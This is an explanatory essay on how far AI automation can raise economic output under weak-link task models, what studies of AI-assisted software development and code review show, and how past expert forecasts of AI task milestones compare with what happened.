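Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Economists often use a more general model in which plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in 2019, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build on their work. Leaving out some constants, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Yᵢ:

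Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far buyers switch to something when it gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves relative to everything else, its relative use rises by a factor of 2^σ. At a σ of 1, relative use doubles and computing's share of spending stays the same. At 0.3, relative use rises by only 23%, so its share of spending falls.

Jones and Tonetti set σ for tasks at 0.3. They point out that the share of US business income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. They also cite estimates of how easily businesses substitute machines for workers, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, σ for tasks must be lower than the value for substituting machines for workers.

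When σ is below 1, tasks are "weak links", and an infinite amount of some of them still gives finite output. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At a σ of 0.5 this is the same as the simple limit, and at 0.3 it is much lower. But the formula leaves the people who used to do the automated tasks idle. If people did every task to begin with, were equally good at all of them and now move to the remaining ones, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ):

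| s | Simple limit | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.2 | 720 |

The last column is higher than the simple limit because the abundant tasks make up for a little of the shortage in the scarce ones. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the actual gain might start near the third column and move towards the fourth.

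Jones and Tonetti apply the version with idle workers to the US economy. Software is about 2% of output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 1%. If AI did all the cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, the gain would be about 19% (they print 18%). If the people who had done that work all moved to the remaining jobs, doubling the labour there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. With a σ of 0.75, output would be 3.4 times as large even if those workers stayed idle, so the forecast depends heavily on σ, which economists have had to estimate from past data.

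Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. In one simulation by Jones and Tonetti, AI continues past trends and growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and output becomes infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are automated.

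Jones and Tonetti's history of automation supports the idea that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do each one. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth after 1950 if they had kept improving their machines but automated no new tasks. This figure is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, and on the assumption that businesses automate the most labour-intensive tasks first. Jones and Tonetti justify that assumption with Moravec's paradox, which nobody has properly tested.

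Gaps in what machines can do can also make wages rise instead of fall. If machines do 90% of the work for almost nothing and everyone moves to the other 10%, each person contributes to ten times as much output and can earn far more than before. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers first take the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and wages rise with computer productivity. Later they take most jobs, and wages can fall. A long period of rising pay would therefore be poor evidence that pay will keep rising once machines can do the remaining tasks.

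### Reorganising the work

The share of tasks that machines can do, as measured today, reflects how people divided up the work when they did all of it, and businesses can divide it differently. A dishwasher sprays plates with hot water inside a closed box instead of scrubbing them by feel, and someone only has to load and empty it. An engineer who had asked whether machines could hold a plate and a sponge would have badly underestimated how much of the washing-up they could do.

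Jones and Tonetti allow for this to some extent. In their model, the task of tilling soil stays the same while the method changes from hand tools to an ox and plough and then to a GPS-guided tractor. But new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests treating AI as a digital workforce that grows with investment, which would ease the shortage of human labour that causes the slow growth. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

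Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon the remaining tasks will be automated.

Hanson expected reorganisation to happen in stages. A very fast upload would gain little at first, because its colleagues and the processes it managed would still run at human speed. As uploads became a larger part of the economy, whole communities of them could speed up. Similarly, AI agents could do more in a company designed around them than in one where a person must approve each step.

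### What happened in software

Software development is a good place to test both views because programmers use AI heavily and record each step of their work. They usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5-fold to AI, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month.

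Review couldn't keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and it relied on AI for much of the extra work:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Careful human attention per reviewer barely increased, and most of the additional pull requests went without it.

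This partly supports the case for reorganisation, because review was a bottleneck that the company could largely bypass. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. Adopting AI also raised output unevenly, by 44% in newer projects and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

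Programmers disagree about how much people should stay involved in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side as believing that people must stay accountable at every step. On the other side, the company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the process, from writing code to releasing software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The gains shrink at every step:

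| Measure | Output with all three kinds of AI tool (without = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. If developers worked the same hours and the simple limit applied, AI must have taken over at least 23% of the work behind a release, since 1/(1 − 0.23) is about 1.3.

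Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort needed at the next. Their formula for unlimited automation of the earlier step has the same form as Jones and Tonetti's, but replaces s with the percentage increase in the next step's output when the earlier step's output rises by 1%. If 1% more code raised the next step's output by 0.9%, unlimited code would raise it only 2.2-fold.

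### From today's companies to fully capable AI

The σ of 0.25 measures how poorly more code makes up for scarce human effort. It doesn't show what happens once AI can supply that effort itself. In Demirer and colleagues' model, people stop working on any step where AI's work needs no review. If that happened at every step, human effort would no longer limit output, which could grow with the number of copies. Their calculation also holds human effort at the later steps fixed, although a company could move programmers from writing code to reviewing it.

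Data from individual companies can show which steps delay the work today and how quickly companies find ways around them. He et al. warn that their results are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company they studied placed no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Demirer et al. leave out most software that companies build for their own use, where reorganisation might go furthest. Neither study can test Hanson's prediction about wages, because the AI tools couldn't do a programmer's whole job.

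Some limits may remain even after AI can do the whole job. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared in the largest marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. Fully capable AI could make better apps and help people find them, but people would still have limited time to use them.

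## How task-by-task forecasts have fared

How much work cheap copies of AI can take over depends on when AI can do the tasks that still need people. AI researchers have been forecasting those dates for particular tasks since 2016, and enough of the dates have passed to compare some of the forecasts with what happened.

### How to score a forecast about a task

Nobody can score a forecast unless it specifies the exact task, a date or a probability, and what counts as done. The median respondent to a 2018 survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), expected machines to be able to do 40% of paid human tasks within five years. That deadline passed in 2023, but we can't tell whether the forecast was right because there is no agreed list of tasks to count. Respondents were also asked whether fully self-driving cars, which need no human driver anywhere, would be available by the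 end of 2021, and the answer is clearly no.

The Brier score, a common way to score probability forecasts, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A median date is one by which the forecaster thinks a task has a 50% chance of being done. That forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task is done by then, so a single median date can't be right or wrong. Over many tasks, about half should be done by their median dates.

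AI Impacts runs the largest series of surveys. They ask when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A successful demonstration therefore shows that the task is feasible, but a task that hasn't been demonstrated may also be feasible, because the laboratories may not have tried it.

The survey's standard for tasks also leaves out cost, so a robot that folded shirts perfectly at $500 a shirt would meet the standard for laundry. The questions about whole occupations and about HLMI do take cost into account.

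### Four surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round of the survey, which covered 32 tasks. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the questions. The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the original tasks and added seven. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the fourth round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

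| Answers collected | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The first two rounds invited people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and the later rounds drew on six conferences and journals. According to Portfolio, the analysis of the fourth round covers only 1,580 of its responses, because it excludes people invited by mistake. The fourth round probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in those conferences and journals.

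Each respondent gives three pairs of dates and probabilities. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average all the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. In 2023 each person dated four tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. In 2016 some tasks had as few as 24 estimates, so a difference of a year or two between tasks in that round means little.

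ChatGPT came out between the second and third rounds, and over that period researchers changed their forecast for HLMI much more than their forecasts for particular tasks. The HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier. The forecasts for the 32 original tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

### Ten forecasts and what happened

The table compares the 2016 and 2023 forecasts with what happened. "By 2033" means that the 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to do the task within ten years.

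| Task | Main skill | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school history essay | Language | 2026 | By 2033 | Met by 2023, when GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history exam that includes essays |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the bestseller list | Language | 2049 | By 2033 | No confirmed case |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | Reasoning | 2050 | By 2033 | Met in 2025, when DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on a paper where the best person got 90 |
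| Routinely state and prove publishable theorems | Reasoning | 2059 | 2045 | Disputed: OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts in October 2026 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Reasoning | Not asked | 2050 | Disputed: a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | Perception | 2024 | By 2033 | Roughly met in 2022 by OpenAI's Whisper |
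| Beat the best StarCraft II players using only video of the screen | Perception, planning | 2022 | By 2033 | Not met as worded |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Motor skill | 2022 | By 2033 | Not met: 95% success, but at about a fifth of human speed |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | Motor skill | 2024 | By 2033 | Not met |
| Install the wiring in a new house | Motor skill | Not asked | 2040 | Not met |

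Whether several of these forecasts count as correct depends on small details of wording. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, three years before the forecast date. But it received information about the game directly from the software instead of watching the screen, and it didn't show that it could win half its games against the very best players. Someone who remembers the forecast as "AI will be good at StarCraft by 2022" would mark it correct, even though AlphaStar didn't meet the conditions in the full question.

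The survey's question about famous open problems requires a machine to solve one "without more input from humans". A mathematician working with a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof doesn't clearly count. If later evidence shows the model needed no help, the 2023 forecast was 24 years too late. The question about theorems sets a standard that is harder still to meet, because a machine must routinely think of worthwhile theorems as well as prove them. OpenAI's manuscripts are too recent for journals to have judged most of them.

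Some forecasts were accurate. In 2016, researchers expected a program to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020. In 2019, Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat leading professionals at six-player poker.

### Do the errors run one way?

The table seems to show language and mathematics arriving earlier than forecast and physical tasks arriving later. Part of that pattern comes from when we are looking. In 2026, a forecast of 2050 can turn out to be too late, if the task has already been done, but it can't yet turn out to be too early. A forecast of 2022 for a task that still hasn't been done can only have been too early. Researchers gave mathematics distant dates and laundry a near one, so any errors visible by now had to fit the pattern.

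The order of events is better evidence because it can be checked before every date has passed. In 2016 researchers expected robots to match shop employees at folding laundry 28 years before a program matched the best Putnam entrants, but the program came first. In 2023 they still expected a robot to wire a house five years before AI could routinely produce publishable mathematics. That forecast isn't settled, but AI is now much closer to the mathematics than to the wiring. No robot in the Epoch AI review had tried to connect the cables inside a computer's case.

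In 2023 the survey asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). Construction and repair were not in the top five. Respondents may have chosen these fields because they knew the difficulties of their own work best, or because they thought of the jobs that people find most intellectually demanding.

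Some tasks don't fit the pattern. The StarCraft task involves no robot, yet as worded it is four years overdue. Nobody has confirmed an AI-written bestseller, although the 2023 respondents thought one would be feasible within ten years. AI managed speech transcription, a perceptual task, roughly on time.

The errors aren't independent either. Advances in language models affected the essay, the theorems and the Putnam contest, while the lack of touch sensing and robot data holds back laundry, LEGO and wiring. The ten tasks therefore give much less evidence than ten independent tests would. They support the modest conclusion that researchers in 2016 underestimated how soon symbolic work would become feasible relative to manual work, but they don't justify a rule for correcting the next forecast, such as subtracting 20 years from every date for mathematics.

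### Why do tasks and jobs get different dates?

In every round, researchers predicted that full automation of labour would come decades after HLMI. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. This is strange, because full automation applies HLMI's standard to occupations instead of tasks, and an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. If machines could do all the tasks, they should be able to do the jobs, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

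The 2016 answers contain an even sharper contradiction. Respondents who had studied in North America as undergraduates gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 74 years. But they expected machines to be able to do the job of an AI researcher only after about 124 years, even though HLMI would cover that job.

Different people answered the two questions, so few individuals contradicted themselves. But the survey assigned the questions at random, and two random groups of researchers shouldn't differ by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests several possible causes:

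- Respondents who were asked about full automation first dated four particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and then named a job they expected to be among the last. Thinking about a difficult example may have made the whole goal seem further away.
- They may have imagined physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.
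- Only the HLMI question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

The survey can't show how much each of these contributed. Another experiment in the same survey shows that wording strongly affects the answers. In 2023, researchers who were asked in which year HLMI would reach a 50% chance gave answers averaging 17 years, while those who were asked how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years gave answers that implied 34 years. AI Impacts reports the combined figure because it doesn't know which way of asking is more accurate.

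Forecasts can also stay nearly the same when the question changes a great deal. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2060. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, and AI experts gave a median of 2061. Grace and colleagues also got 2061, for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Easier milestones should come sooner, so respondents were probably forecasting a vague idea of human-level AI instead of the milestone they were given.

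Comparing answers to the same question across rounds avoids most of these problems. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier and the date for full automation 66 years earlier. These shifts are good evidence that researchers now expect faster progress, even if neither date deserves much trust.

### Forecasts based on what makes work hard

Other forecasters started from a theory of which skills machines lack. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge the speed of other cars, watch for pedestrians and guess what everyone will do next. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules such a driver follows.

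Google was testing self-driving cars on Californian roads by 2010. As with Autor's argument about tacit knowledge, machine learning removed the need to write down all the rules, and robotaxis now make left turns routinely. Levy and Murnane gave no date, so it is hard to say exactly how wrong they were. Driverless rides didn't open to the general public until 2020, so their left-turn example remained a sensible guide to employment for about 16 years after publication.

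Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, made a more systematic attempt in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They named three bottlenecks that would protect jobs: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence. Their method had three steps:

1. They asked machine-learning researchers to help label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not.
2. They fitted a statistical model that predicted those labels from nine features of each job in the O\*NET catalogue, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation.
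3. They used the model to give all 702 occupations a probability of automation.

Frey and Osborne estimated how likely it was that computers could technically take over each job, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Jobs with a probability above 70% made up 47% of US employment. Newspapers often reported this as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear, but Frey and Osborne didn't predict how many employers would automate them. The survival of most of those jobs therefore doesn't refute the estimates, though the loose deadline makes them hard to score.

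The model gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of automation, and writers and software developers about 4% each. Thirteen years later, language models write fluent prose and working programs, while no robot in Epoch AI's 2026 review had cooked a complete pasta dish from scratch. The ranking is a poor guide to which of the three occupations has changed most, though the low figures for writers and developers aren't wrong yet, because machines haven't fully taken over any of the three.

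The mistake about cooks is surprising because manipulation was one of the three bottlenecks. The nine features came from descriptions of what each job demands of people. A cook may be described as needing only moderate finger dexterity by human standards, but that level is still beyond robots.

Frey and Osborne revisited the question in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024) and accepted that AI had made progress on creative work and on social interaction through a screen. They still expected people to keep an advantage in face-to-face relationships, truly original work, and physical tasks in unpredictable surroundings. The physical bottleneck has held up best since 2013, which fits the survey results.

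### Forecasters who check their own records

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that humanoids will soon be dexterous, published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel. He has reviewed it every New Year since and plans to continue until 2050. For most of the predicted events he gave a "no earlier than" year, and for some he also gave a year by which they would have happened.

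His forecast for a robot that can find its way around almost any US home gives separate dates for a laboratory demonstration (no earlier than 2026), an expensive product (2030) and an affordable one (2035). This handles cost better than the surveys do, because a reader can see which stage is late. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040.

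A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event comes early. A forecaster who expects everything to take a long time can therefore build an excellent record in a slow-moving field, and Brooks chose mostly physical technologies. His record is good evidence against people who promised robots and driverless cars within a couple of years, but much weaker evidence about mathematics or programming.

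The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for numerical forecasts about AI and measures their accuracy over time, according to *Bloomberg*, via Insider.gr. In a tournament it ran in 2022, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The experts' Brier score on this question is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

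The institute found similar errors on other benchmarks, which makes bad luck on one question a less likely explanation. In 2026 it reported that recent results suggest the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating benchmark progress. Portfolio reports that the public expected even less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies.

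The experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. It would be a mistake to raise these forecasts because the experts were too cautious about a mathematics contest. The use of AI at work depends on what employers buy and how people use it, and the experts may be too optimistic about both.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, instead predicted faster progress than occurred. It forecast that agents would score 65% on the computer-use test OSWorld by mid-2025, but they didn't reach that level until later in the year. In February 2026 its authors, who include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, graded their forecasts for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged that most of their qualitative predictions were roughly on schedule.

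In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take 23 ÷ 0.65, or about 35 months, and arrive in March 2028. This calculation uses a constant pace, but in the scenario AI speeds up its own development, so an early delay could have larger effects later.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, moved its forecast earlier again in the spring of 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements of time horizons. An automated coder means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Outsiders will find it hard to tell when this definition has been met, since no company will face exactly that choice.

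The two records are compatible. Most experts expected too little progress on benchmarks, while the group that expected the most was too optimistic by about a third over the first year of its forecast.

### With and without a robot

Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI, and only one of them requires a robot. The "weakly general" AI question requires a single system that can hold a convincing text conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general AI system" question requires passing a much tougher two-hour conversation test with images and sound, high scores on exam and programming benchmarks, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from its instructions.

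In July 2026 the median forecasts were August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. For several reasons, the four-year gap is not a good measure of how long forecasters expect robots to take to catch up.

Besides the robot, the second question has a longer conversation test, which could delay it even without the other differences because judges will be trying hard to expose the machine. Someone also has to run the tests. The first question refers to the kind of Turing test used in the Loebner Prize, a contest that has ended, and companies have little reason to spend money on an old video game. The date forecast for the first question may therefore partly reflect how long it will take for someone to run its tests.

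A question with several conditions also gets a later date than any one of them would get alone. Suppose forecasters give the software conditions a 70% chance of being met by October 2032, and the robot condition the same chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The median date for the whole question is then about October 2032, although the median for the robot condition alone is earlier.

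The two questions also attract different forecasters, about 1,800 on the first and 1,900 on the second. Who makes the forecast can matter a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel defines AGI as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so no robot is needed. In 2026 the panel's median expert forecast AGI for 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That is about 18 years later than Metaculus's date for a system that can also build a model car.
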